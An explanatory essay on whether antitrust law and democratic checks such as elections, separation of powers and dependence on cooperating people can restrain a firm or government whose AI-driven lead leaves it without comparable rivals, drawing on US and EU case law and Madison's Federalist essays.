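# Competition law and democratic checks when one actor has no comparable rivals

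## What do competition law and democratic checks assume about rivals?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of market position by powerful firms. Its core in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. In the European Union, the rule for powerful firms is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Democratic constitutions constrain governments. They make rulers stand for election, divide authority among a legislature, an executive and courts, and list things that none of these may do. The two systems grew up separately, but both assume that people who hold power use it more carefully when somebody else can resist or replace them.

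The idea is harder to apply to a company or government with no comparable rivals. AI is one reason to consider that case, because an actor with the best AI systems could use them for the research that produces better ones (self-improvement) and might widen its lead. Whether customers, voters or courts could still restrain such an actor depends on how each limit works and how much power the people imposing it need.

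### Three ways to limit power

If a restaurant starts serving smaller portions at higher prices, its customers can go to another one nearby. This is replacement, a limit on power that works because others can take over the holder's customers, voters or office. Nobody has to tell the owner what to do, but customers need another restaurant with free tables and food of roughly the same standard.

Now suppose the restaurant is the only one in town. The owner still cannot open on a Friday night if the cooks and waiters stay at home. Dependence limits power because the holder needs people who can refuse to cooperate, so it can work without a rival restaurant. It works only if the cooks can afford to refuse, act together, and are hard for the owner to do without, so a machine that cooks would weaken it.

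A health inspector can also close the kitchen. This is outside enforcement, in which a body that can compel the holder applies a rule to it. The inspector does not need to know how to cook, but she has to find out what goes on in the kitchen, and she needs the police behind her in case the owner ignores the notice.

Only replacement strictly requires a comparable rival, meaning another actor with similar capability that could take the leader's place or resist it. Dependence can constrain a leader even when the people it depends on are individually weak. Outside enforcement requires an enforcer stronger than the party it regulates, at least during the dispute.

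### What competition law relies on

Competition law relies on both customers' ability to replace a supplier and enforcement by an outside authority. In the restaurant business, for example, the state uses its power to compel to keep the market open to other restaurants, but it doesn't run restaurants itself and usually doesn't set their prices.

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), University of Michigan law professor Daniel Crane lists four assumptions behind competition law. The first is that competitive markets are the best source of information about what consumers want and which producers are efficient. The second is that these markets give producers a reason to serve consumers. The third is that the concentration of economic power in very large firms is not inevitable, and the fourth is that legal rules, with people to enforce them, can control anticompetitive conduct. The first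 two explain why anyone would want competition. The last two concern relative strength. If one firm must always win, the state has no rival to protect, and if the winner can always evade the rules, the state cannot protect a rival. Crane thinks the system would make no sense without both of these last two assumptions.

Competition law can accommodate a firm that has no equal this year, provided that another firm could overtake it later. Some markets have room for only one large firm at a time, and American courts accept that firms there may compete for the whole market, with one temporary leader replacing another. Crane recounts Richard Posner, the judge and scholar, arguing that nobody can safely assume even a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could) will last forever, because technology and tastes change.

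Crane expects AI and related technologies to break all four assumptions. He thinks they scale so well that a few giant firms will dominate, and that monopolists will gain better tools for excluding rivals than enforcers will have for catching them. These are the right two developments to look for, but he infers them from tendencies such as economies of scale, and he calls the timing and shape of the change highly speculative.

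### The vocabulary of market power

Lawyers have fairly exact terms for describing when buyers can no longer switch to a rival. They start with the relevant market, which is the set of products within a geographic area that buyers regard as reasonable substitutes. A firm's market share is its portion of that market, usually measured by sales but sometimes by users or another measure.

How a court defines the market can decide a monopoly case. In the 1950s the US Supreme Court had to determine whether cellophane was its own market or part of a larger one for flexible packaging. Du Pont produced over 70% of the cellophane in the United States, but cellophane made up less than 20% of flexible-packaging sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*. The department withdrew that report in 2009, but it is still a useful collection of the court's definitions. The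 court chose the larger market. Critics objected that du Pont was already charging a monopoly price, and that almost anything looks like a substitute when the price is high enough.

Market power is the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. A small amount is common. The Department of Justice gives the example of a dry cleaner whose customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block or two. Monopoly power, the term that matters under the Sherman Act, is the power to control prices or exclude competition in a defined market. American courts generally also expect that power to last.

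The European counterpart of monopoly power is dominance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) define a dominant firm as one whose economic strength lets it prevent effective competition, because it can behave "to an appreciable extent independently" of competitors, customers and ultimately consumers. The Commission treats dominance as a yes-or-no matter, while market power comes in degrees. Neither monopoly power nor dominance is an offence in itself. The Sherman Act prohibits getting or keeping monopoly power by anticompetitive means, and Article 102 prohibits abusing a dominant position. Such abuse includes shutting out competitors and exploiting customers directly, for instance through excessive prices or unfair trading conditions.

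The European definition of dominance comes close to describing a firm without comparable rivals. But it covers independence from competitors and customers, not from the state, so a firm can be fully dominant under the definition and still pay the fines the state imposes on it.

### Madison's argument

Democratic constitutions use all three limits. Elections let voters replace the government. Courts provide a limited form of outside enforcement by applying rules to ministers and agencies, but they belong to the same state and rely on others to carry out their judgments. Every government also depends on officials to process its orders and on citizens to pay taxes and obey the law.

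The best-known account of how the parts fit together comes from James Madison, who helped to draft the US Constitution and argued for its ratification in the *Federalist* essays of 1787 and 1788. In *The Federalist 48*, he wrote that it is not enough to write down the limits of each branch and trust to these "parchment barriers", and he offered two states as proof. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but it left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, wrote that opposition to the legislature was therefore unlikely and would have achieved nothing anyway. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had violated trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed,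 and passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read.

The two examples show that written limits can fail when the people who should enforce them depend for their income on the body that breaks them. But two examples chosen by an advocate do not prove that such limits always fail.

Madison's argument in *The Federalist 51* requires only a rough balance between the branches of government, which a constitution's designers can create. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and that those who run each branch should have the legal means and personal motive to resist the others, with defences that match the danger of attack. Taken alone, this would require comparable rivals, but Madison conceded a few lines later that no constitution can give every branch an equal power of self-defence, because the legislature is bound to be the strongest in a republic.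 He therefore proposed to divide the legislature into chambers with different modes of election and to strengthen the executive.

That method suits power that the constitution grants. It is less clear how the method would apply to a capability that someone developed in a laboratory.

Madison also ranked his limits on government, calling dependence on the people the primary control and the rival branches, with their competing ambitions, "auxiliary precautions". His "dependence" is broader than the term as defined above, since it includes voters' power to remove a government.

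Madison made a separate argument about society at large in *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787. It defines a faction as any group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the lasting good of the community. A large republic contains so many interests that no single one is likely to outnumber the rest. Even if a majority shared an unjust aim, its members would find it hard to discover their own strength and act together. Their need for one another's agreement would also hold them back, because distrust grows with the number of people who must agree to a dishonourable plan.

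Madison measured a faction's strength by its number of members. He dealt with minority factions briefly, arguing that they may clog the administration and convulse society, but that the majority can defeat them by regular vote. A small group whose power came from machines would be a minority faction by his definition, but his argument would be reassuring only if losing the vote still stopped the group.

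### Three kinds of superiority

People say that an AI company is "ahead" and may mean any of three things.

A large market share is one sign of market power, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (Hovenkamp, 2025) explains that power also depends on whether rivals can expand. If a firm with 90% of a market cuts its output to raise the price, and its rivals can expand immediately at no cost, they fill the gap and the price doesn't change. If rivals cannot expand at all, even a firm with a fairly low share can raise the price. Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, considers a high share of a purely digital market mostly harmless, since serving another user of a social network costs almost nothing. Expansion may be harder in AI services, because every answer uses computing capacity and a rival short of chips cannot take on millions of customers overnight.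 The European Commission regards dominance as generally unlikely below a 40% share, but possible where competitors face serious capacity limits.

Another is a capability lead, meaning how far one actor's AI systems are ahead of everyone else's, measured in months or as a ratio of performance. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use earns no revenue from selling it, so the model adds nothing to its share of any market. Competition authorities do consider capability. The Commission accepts research spending and patents as measures of a firm's position in research-heavy markets, and its list of possible barriers to entry includes first-mover advantage, the recruitment of talent and access to data that others cannot replicate. It also warns that high market shares may be short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. A capability lead therefore matters to a competition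 lawyer mainly as a reason why rivals cannot catch up, and that argument depends on evidence that the lead will last.

The remaining kind of superiority is the ability to defy the state. An actor has it when a court order, a tax demand or a police visit no longer changes what it does. This ability does not depend on market share. A town's water company may have the whole market, with pipes no better than those of the next town, and still do everything its regulator tells it to, while an armed band in a remote valley may sell nothing and ignore the government for years. Competition authorities do not ordinarily measure this ability, because their own powers depend on firms not having it.

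An advantage in one area can help an actor gain an advantage in another. Better AI may win customers, and the revenue may buy influence over officials. But each step needs its own evidence, and market shares or test scores do not show that an actor can defy a court.

The checks on a leading actor also depend on who it is. A company faces customers who may leave, staff who may resign, and a government that can compel it. A government faces voters, other branches and its own officials, but has no domestic police force above it. When a company and a government act together, the government is no longer an outside enforcer against the company, and it may gain a capability that the rest of the state does not control. This combination is old. Hovenkamp explains that before the Sherman Act, Anglo-American law used the word "monopoly" for an exclusive right that the government had granted by patent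 or corporate charter, and that the grant gave its holder legal authority to remove competitors. The legal meaning of the word later came to include a monopolist who wins by private effort.

### The premise, and a counterexample

Democratic checks can constrain a government that has no armed equal at home. No opposition party, company or citizens' group in an established democracy could defeat the army, yet governments there leave office when they lose elections and comply with court judgments they dislike. This is a counterexample to the premise that competition law and democratic checks can both constrain an actor only if it has comparable rivals.

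In *The Federalist 46*, published in January 1788, Madison calculated that the United States could support a regular army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face a state militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. He thought this advantage of at least sixteen to one would protect constitutional government. Citizens no longer have such an advantage, because only the regular forces have aircraft and armour, but American constitutional government has survived without it.

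The premise is false for democratic governments if "comparable" means comparable in force, but it might hold if it means comparable at winning votes. An opposition party needs no army of its own, because whoever wins the election takes over the ministries, the treasury and the soldiers on the same day. In a market, by contrast, a competitor that wins customers from a leading company does not get that company's laboratories and has to build its own. Similarly, voters who change their government would not automatically acquire an AI system that belongs to a private firm.

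Governments without an armed equal may also have kept to their constitutions mainly because they depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, including those who staff the army and the tax office. In the same essay, Madison counted the people's "refusal to co-operate with the officers of the Union" as a serious obstacle well before any shooting. If so, the absence of rivals is less alarming than it first appears, and it matters more whether the government still needs the people who might refuse.

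## Does competition law forbid a firm to be far ahead of everyone else?

Competition law does not make monopoly power or dominance an offence in itself, so a company may take almost a whole market by making a better product. The law restricts how a company gains and keeps that position, and European law prohibits more practices than American law does. Governments can also act when there has been no offence. Merger control can stop two firms from combining before any harm occurs, and a few countries let an authority restructure a market in which nobody has broken a rule.

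### How American courts decide

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market, and Congress left the courts to work out what that verb means. Judge Learned Hand made the boldest attempt in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. His appeals court made the final decision because the Supreme Court lacked six justices qualified to hear the case. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium ingot. Its market share was 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on whether one counted recycled metal and the ingot that Alcoa turned into its own products. Hand used the highest figure, partly because Alcoa's past output determined how much scrap could later compete with its new ingot. He thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% doubtful and 33% certainly too little.

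Hand then asked how Alcoa had gained its monopoly. He wrote that a producer might be the sole survivor of a fair contest "by virtue of his superior skill, foresight and industry", and that such a winner "must not be turned upon when he wins". He was willing to assume that Alcoa had behaved honestly since 1912, but he did not accept that this exception protected it. Between 1912 and 1934 Alcoa had raised its annual output from under 42 million pounds to about 327 million, always expanding before anyone else could get started, and Hand could "think of no more effective exclusion" than meeting every newcomer with new capacity.

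Taken literally, that condemns a firm for expanding quickly to meet demand, which is hard to reconcile with what he had just said about winners. A frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability) that orders data centres years before its customers need them would look a lot like Alcoa.

Later courts kept the remark about winners and mostly dropped the hostility to expansion. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the Supreme Court defined the offence in two parts, which judges still cite. The firm must have monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through a superior product, business acumen or historic accident. *Grinnell* was an easy case. A group of alarm companies held 87% of the market for protection services run from insurer-approved central stations. Two of them had bought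 30 other alarm businesses, and the group had divided up territories under agreements going back to 1906. Its largest member cut prices to meet competition while raising them in cities where it had none.

The same appeals court that decided *Alcoa* went further in *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979). Kodak, which dominated the film business, had launched a new camera and film together without warning other camera makers, who then had no compatible cameras to sell. The court held that Kodak had no duty to warn them, so a monopolist may develop a new product in secret and launch it without notice to its rivals.

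The D.C. Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the fullest modern version of the test in its judgment against Microsoft. Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on computers with Intel-compatible processors. The judges agreed with Microsoft that a share this large can mislead, because a new firm might soon enter, so they looked at why none had. Users wanted an operating system with plenty of applications, and developers wanted to write for the system with the most users, which protected Windows from newcomers. The judges rejected Microsoft's argument that software changes too fast for courts to infer power from market structure.

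The law prohibits exclusionary conduct, which keeps rivals out by means other than offering a better or cheaper product. The D.C. Circuit required the plaintiff to show that the conduct harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers, and said explicitly that harm to one or more competitors is not enough. If the plaintiff shows this, the firm can offer a justification, for example that the conduct made its product work better. The plaintiff must then rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighs it.

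Microsoft's restrictive contracts with computer makers and internet providers had kept Netscape's web browser away from users, and the D.C. Circuit held that most of them violated Section 2. A browser could not replace Windows in 2001 and might never have done so, but the court held that Section 2 covers action against "nascent" threats. This matters for a firm without comparable rivals, because the only threat to it may be a small company with an unusual product.

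### Refusing to share

The Supreme Court further strengthened the leader's position in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a monopolist may also charge monopoly prices, which he called "an important element of the free-market system". He reasoned that the chance to charge them, "at least for a short period", attracts people who take risks and innovate.

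Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and Congress had ordered it to share that network with competitors. Rivals complained that it was leaving their orders unfilled. Regulators had already penalised Verizon for that, and the Supreme Court declined to add a duty to share under the Sherman Act. It reasoned that forced sharing weakens the incentive to build anything worth sharing and requires judges to act as central planners, setting prices and terms. It added that forced sharing might help competitors collude.

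An exception barely survives. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski areas at Aspen cancelled a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell him its own lift tickets even at the full retail price, and a jury was entitled to conclude that it had given up money to ruin him. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson takes a version of this rule from a case against Facebook and applies it to computing power. Under that version, the firm must have dealt with the rival voluntarily before, must sell the same thing to other customers in a similar position, and must be sacrificing short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude competition.

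Slawson thinks a plaintiff would easily win against a dominant cloud company that cut off every AI developer except its own partner while it had spare capacity to sell. He thinks the company would win just as easily if it took the capacity back for its own AI division and got a substantially better model. He worries about the case in between, where the company takes the capacity back but its model hardly improves. The company would probably escape liability under the Facebook version of the test, because trying to improve its model is a conceivable reason for taking the capacity back. His market facts date from 2023, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

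A developer that has never sold access to its best model faces even less legal risk, because it has no earlier dealing to break off. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court also stressed that Verizon did not otherwise offer the services at issue to the public. A company could extend its lead by using an unreleased model for self-improvement, and American competition law would provide no ready ground for making it share the model.

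### Abuse of dominance in the European Union

Article 102 applies to a dominant firm however it became dominant. In *Michelin* (1983), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, said that such a firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. Some practices that are harmless in a small firm, such as a discount for customers who buy everything from it, can therefore be illegal for a dominant one. But the Court explained in *Post Danmark I* (2012) that Article 102 does not stop a firm from becoming dominant on its merits, and does not exist to keep less efficient competitors in business.

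EU law differs most sharply from American law on price. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court held that a dominant firm abuses its position by charging a price with no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. The test is whether the gap between cost and price is excessive and, if so, whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The Court rejected the pricing finding against United Brands because the Commission had not worked out the company's costs. Authorities have since used the rule sparingly, mostly against sellers of old medicines. In 2021 the drug company Aspen agreed to cut its European prices for six cancer drugs by about 73% on average.

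A firm with a large capability lead would be harder to catch this way. Much of its cost is research, including failed research, and someone has to decide how much of that to charge to the product that worked. There may also be no competing product good enough for the comparison.

Most Article 102 cases are about exclusion, though, and the Court needs a way to distinguish it from hard competition. One tool is the as-efficient-competitor test, which is whether a hypothetical rival with the dominant firm's costs could match its offer without losing money. The Court relied on this idea in *Post Danmark I*, in which the Danish postal company had won large customers from its main rival with low prices. One of those prices was below the company's average total cost but above the extra cost of serving the customer, and the Court held that this alone did not make it an abuse. The Court returned to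 the test in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion, chiefly for rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. The Court held that the lower court should have examined Intel's objections to how the Commission had run the test. The lower court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2024.

An invented example shows how the test works and where it goes wrong. A customer needs 100 units. The leader charges €10 each, or €9 each if the customer buys all 100 from it. A rival can realistically supply only 20. If the customer buys those 20 from the rival, it loses the discount and pays the leader €800 for the other 80. Buying all 100 from the leader would cost €900, so to match that total the rival can charge no more than €100 for its 20 units, or €5 each.

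If it costs the leader €6 to make a unit, an equally efficient rival would lose money at €5, so the rebate fails the test. If the leader then invents a process that cuts its cost to €3, an equally efficient rival would make a profit at €5, so the rebate passes. The leader's rebates therefore pass more easily as its cost advantage grows. But no equally efficient rival exists. The actual rivals have costs of €7, and the rebate shuts them out. Without it, they could have sold their 20 units at any price between €7 and €10, and the customer would have gained.

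The Court of Justice addressed this difficulty in *Post Danmark II* (2015). The same postal company had about 95% of the Danish market for bulk mail, and a legal monopoly covered 70% of that market. The Court held that the as-efficient-competitor test was irrelevant where the structure of the market made it practically impossible for an equally efficient competitor to emerge, and that even a less efficient one might put useful pressure on the dominant firm. That reasoning fits the €7 rivals exactly. It is less certain that the Court would extend it to a position built entirely on invention, since Post Danmark owed part of its advantage to a statute. In *Google Shopping* (2024), the Court confirmed that the Commission need not prove in every case that the conduct could exclude an equally efficient competitor.

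Europe has also treated near-monopolists more harshly on other grounds. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), a group of shipping lines with over 90% of the traffic on a route cut its prices selectively to drive out its only competitor, and the Court found an abuse without finding that the prices were below cost. Advocate General Nial Fennelly, who advised the Court in the case, thought that "superdominance" brought heavier duties. The Court has not made superdominance a separate legal category. It said in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that the degree of dominance generally bears on how large the effects of the conduct are, not on whether an abuse exists.

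*TeliaSonera* also shows how much EU and American law can differ. In *linkLine* (2009), the American Supreme Court held that a firm with no duty to supply its rivals, and no predatory prices of its own, need not leave them a profit margin. In *TeliaSonera*, the Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier can commit an abuse by squeezing that margin, even if it had no duty to supply. A dominant AI company that sells access to its model to app makers, and competes with them, could therefore break EU law with prices that are lawful under *linkLine*.

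The European rule on outright refusals is also wider, but it does not cover every withheld model. Under *Bronner* (1998), a refusal to share is abusive only if the thing withheld is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked, and the owner has no objective justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms that their owners built for others to use. A model that a developer built for its own researchers still seems to fall under *Bronner*.

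### From 30% to 95% without a merger

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market with five firms holding 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% scores 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. A market with a single firm scores 10,000.

One of the five invents something much better and ends up with 95% of the market, while the other four and a newcomer hold 1% each. The index rises by 6,780 points to 9,030 (9,025 + 5), but merger review never starts because no firm has bought another. If the 15% firm had instead tried to buy the 10% firm at the outset, the index would have risen by only 300 points. Yet that deal would have been presumed harmful under the American merger guidelines of 2023, which apply the presumption when a deal adds more than 100 points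 and takes a market above 1,800.

Suppose that the leader has done nothing except invent and sell. In an American court, it very probably has monopoly power if something stops the small firms from expanding. It still wins, because its conduct does not meet the second part of the *Grinnell* test. It can charge as much as customers will pay, keep its methods secret and refuse to license them to the other five firms. In Europe it is dominant and has the special responsibility, but it has excluded nobody by improper means. The Commission could challenge its prices under *United Brands*, with the difficulties already described, or challenge unfair terms in its contracts. If the small firms could not operate without access to the invention, they could seek it under *Bronner*. Their complaint that they have lost nearly all their customers would fail in both jurisdictions.

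If the leader signed five-year contracts under which its customers buy only from it and its main chip suppliers sell to nobody else, an American court would consider how much of the market the contracts close off, for how long, and whether small firms have another way to reach buyers and chips. In *Microsoft*, the judges accepted that a monopolist's exclusive contracts may be illegal even when they cover less than the 40 or 50% of a market that courts usually look for. They also did not require proof that Netscape would have succeeded, only that Microsoft's conduct seemed reasonably capable of helping to preserve its monopoly. That weakens the argument the leader would make, that its rivals had 1% of the market before the contracts and would have had 1% without them. The leader's best defense would be a real justification, for instance that a chip maker would not build a new factory without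 a guaranteed buyer.

In Europe the same contracts would be presumed abusive, because *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979) established that presumption for exclusive dealing by a dominant firm. Since *Intel*, the Commission has had to address any serious evidence that the contracts could not exclude competitors. The leader, with 95% of the market and five-year contracts, would struggle to produce such evidence. If it argued that the excluded firms were inefficient anyway, the Commission could cite *Post Danmark II* in reply.

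So the contracts are probably illegal in both the United States and Europe. But an order against them would remove only the advantage they added, and the leader would still own the invention.

### Stopping a lead before it opens

Buying a competitor is the only way of getting far ahead that an authority can block in advance. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" allows the government to block a deal based on its predicted effects. Firms must report large deals and wait before closing them, and the EU has a similar system.

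Undoing a merger is much harder than blocking it beforehand. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce competition law, let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in December 2020 to undo both purchases. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for the company, now called Meta, because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. He found that Meta was by then competing with TikTok and YouTube.

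Merger control is hard to apply to AI companies because they can get much of what an acquisition brings without making one. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the developers and received rights to a share of revenue or equity, some rights of consultation and control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had committed to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's computing services. Staff thought that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch partners and could affect other firms' access to computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

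In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) views the same arrangements favourably, as an efficient division of labour in which the platforms supply capital and computing and the developers supply expertise. He adds that developers typically work with several platforms at once, so no single partner shuts the others out. Anthropic fits this pattern, with two partners in the FTC report. Barnett also objects to the Department of Justice's request, during its case over Google's search engine, that Google report every investment in an AI company, including those too small for an ordinary merger filing. But a competition authority would not learn of small early investments from ordinary filings.

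Competition authorities often cannot assess whether a deal harms competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it had no merger to review. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control.

Hiring a whole team raises a similar problem. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, including two of its founders, and paid to license its technology. The CMA decided that the people and their know-how amounted to an enterprise, so the deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but Inflection's turnover was far below the EU thresholds, so the Commission had relied on member states to refer the deal to it. The Court of Justice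 ended that option in September 2024, when it held in *Illumina* that national authorities cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Companies have continued to use this structure. In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a smaller designer of AI chips, and hired its founder and other senior staff.

Merger law can therefore apply, in principle, when a firm takes on a whole team at once, but not when it hires the same engineers one at a time or has no need to hire them.

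### Powers that need no wrongdoing

Some laws give an authority a no-fault power, which lets it change a market's structure without proving that any firm broke the law. Britain has the longest-established version. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if any of the market's features prevent, restrict or distort competition. These include structural remedies, which split a firm or make it sell assets. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main Scottish airports, though BAA had not broken the law by owning them.

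Since 2025 the CMA has also been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance, and a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then write rules of conduct for that company alone. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including the AI summaries in search results but leaving out the Gemini assistant for now. Because the CMA has to look at least five years ahead, this power is better suited than most to dealing with a growing lead, although it may not be possible to forecast AI that far.

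Germany followed in 2023 with section 32f of its competition act. After a sector inquiry, the Federal Cartel Office may find a significant and continuing malfunction of competition and order firms to fix it. As a last resort, it may break up a dominant firm. The office must first conclude that its ordinary powers are not enough.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes a fixed list of duties on large companies it calls "gatekeepers", whether or not they have ever abused their market power. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a listed service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The listed services include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but the Act as passed has no separate category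 for AI models. A system that a laboratory keeps for its own research would also not meet the user thresholds.

The United States came close to something similar before changing course. Crane recounts that the Harvard School, a group of economists and lawyers who dominated American policy from the 1950s to the 1970s, thought a market's structure determined how firms behaved. Because conduct was hard to police, they wanted to act on structure directly. Oliver Williamson, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, argued in 1972 that a firm may stay dominant for years through luck or its rivals' mistakes. He called this a market failure and thought courts should be able to correct it.

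Senator Philip Hart of Michigan proposed the Industrial Reorganization Act, which would have presumed monopoly power if four or fewer companies made half the sales in an industry, if a company earned an after-tax return of more than 15% on its net worth for five years out of seven, or if there had been no substantial price competition for three years. A new commission and a special court would have reorganised such industries. A company could defend itself by showing that its power came solely from valid patents, or that breaking it up would lose substantial economies of scale.

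The bill would have worked badly in the five-firm market. It would have presumed monopoly power even before the invention, because the four largest firms held 90% of the market. After the invention, the firm with 95% might have avoided liability if its lead rested entirely on patents, but a firm that kept the same invention as a trade secret could not have used that defence.

Congress never passed it. In 1979, a national commission set up by President Carter suggested that Congress look further at no-fault cases against persistent monopolies, and Congress did not act on that either. By then, Crane writes, the Chicago School was replacing the Harvard School. Members of the Chicago School denied that concentrated markets necessarily perform badly and had more faith in the state's ability to police conduct.

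### Punishing success

Judge Learned Hand made the best-known case for acting against a monopolist that has done nothing obviously wrong. Alcoa's profits over half a century had been only about 10% on its capital, but he thought this irrelevant because nobody could know what prices a competitor would have forced it to charge. He wrote that many people believe unchallenged power "deadens initiative", and that rivals who know the trade notice savings a customer never could. He also thought that Congress had a social purpose in 1890 and preferred many small producers to a system in which most people "must accept the direction of a few", an argument that applies however brilliant the monopolist is.

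The Supreme Court's reply in *Trinko* is that fewer firms will try to win if winning leads to a lawsuit. Judges will also sometimes mistake a good product for an exclusionary one, and each such error discourages the behaviour the law is meant to protect. Barnett adds that leaders in digital markets tend to lose their position without legal intervention. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple and Google arrived, and the share of American teenagers who said they used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

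In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi start from the same turnover of companies but draw the opposite conclusion. They cite one estimate that half of all American listed companies disappear within about ten and a half years, and another that 209 digital platforms failed over two decades. Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have nonetheless stayed dominant for a long time, which Stucke and Ezrachi attribute to data, network effects and the purchase or copying of challengers. Competition officials have told them that their agencies missed these dynamics at the time. They argue that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it.

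Neither side chose its examples at random, so although the lists of dominant firms that fell and those that survived may both be accurate, we can't tell from either how likely the next leader is to fall. The ruling for Meta complicates both accounts because a new rival had appeared, but only after Meta had spent years near the top while owning two of its most promising challengers.

The incentive argument is also weaker for lasting monopolies than for temporary ones. Scalia defended monopoly prices "at least for a short period", as the reward that draws people into taking risks. Ten years of high profits would give an inventor most of the incentive that a hundred would, because investors heavily discount distant profits. Patents follow the same reasoning and expire after about twenty years. A rule like Williamson's, which applies only once dominance has persisted, would preserve most of the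 reward and would not require a finding that the winner did anything wrong. But it would work poorly against a lead that became unassailable in two or three years, because the waiting period would protect the leader during the only time when a court order might have made a difference.

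## What can a court or regulator do when no rival can replace the leader?

A court that finds a leading company has broken competition law can split the company, make it license its inventions, or make it share something that rivals need. Legislators can regulate the company's prices and service, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Most of these measures come from industries where somebody else could compete once an obstacle was gone, and they are less useful where nobody could compete even then.

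### Splitting the company

Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil. The government sued it in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving it. Standard Oil of New Jersey was a holding company, meaning it mainly owned shares in other companies, and it had to give its own shareholders the shares of 33 subsidiaries. The subsidiaries already had refineries, managers and sales territories, so the break-up didn't require dividing any factories. Competition among them was weak at first, because John D. Rockefeller and the other large shareholders now owned part of each one, but their managers could make their own decisions. In *The Prize* (1990), the historian Daniel Yergin tells how William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana subsidiary, found a way to get more petrol out of crude oil. Headquarters refused him the money to build the equipment, but the Indiana company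 built it after the break-up.

Breaking up the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) worked in long-distance service because competitors such as MCI were already selling it. AT&T ran most of the US telephone system when the government sued it in November 1974. It settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. Long-distance competitors needed the local lines to reach customers, and the lines' new owners had no reason to favour AT&T. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to under 60% in 1995. The local companies remained regulated monopolies for years.

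Both companies were split along existing internal divisions. A frontier developer may have no such divisions, because the same researchers, data centres and main model can serve all its products.

American courts are also reluctant to split a company that did not grow by merger. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order to divide Microsoft in two, and asked for a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this test in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. The Department of Justice wanted Google to sell its Chrome web browser, through which about 20% of American searches reach Google by default.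 Mehta refused because Google also had the best search engine, and after two trials he could not find that the illegal contracts explained enough of its dominance.

He also doubted that the sale would work. The government's own economist estimated that it would move only about 7% of the market to rivals. Chrome relies on Google's engineers and computer systems for data storage, security and much else, and a Google witness feared that a buyer would get "a shadow of current Chrome".

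A company that leads because its AI model is much better would have a stronger defence than Google had, since even less of its position would come from illegal conduct.

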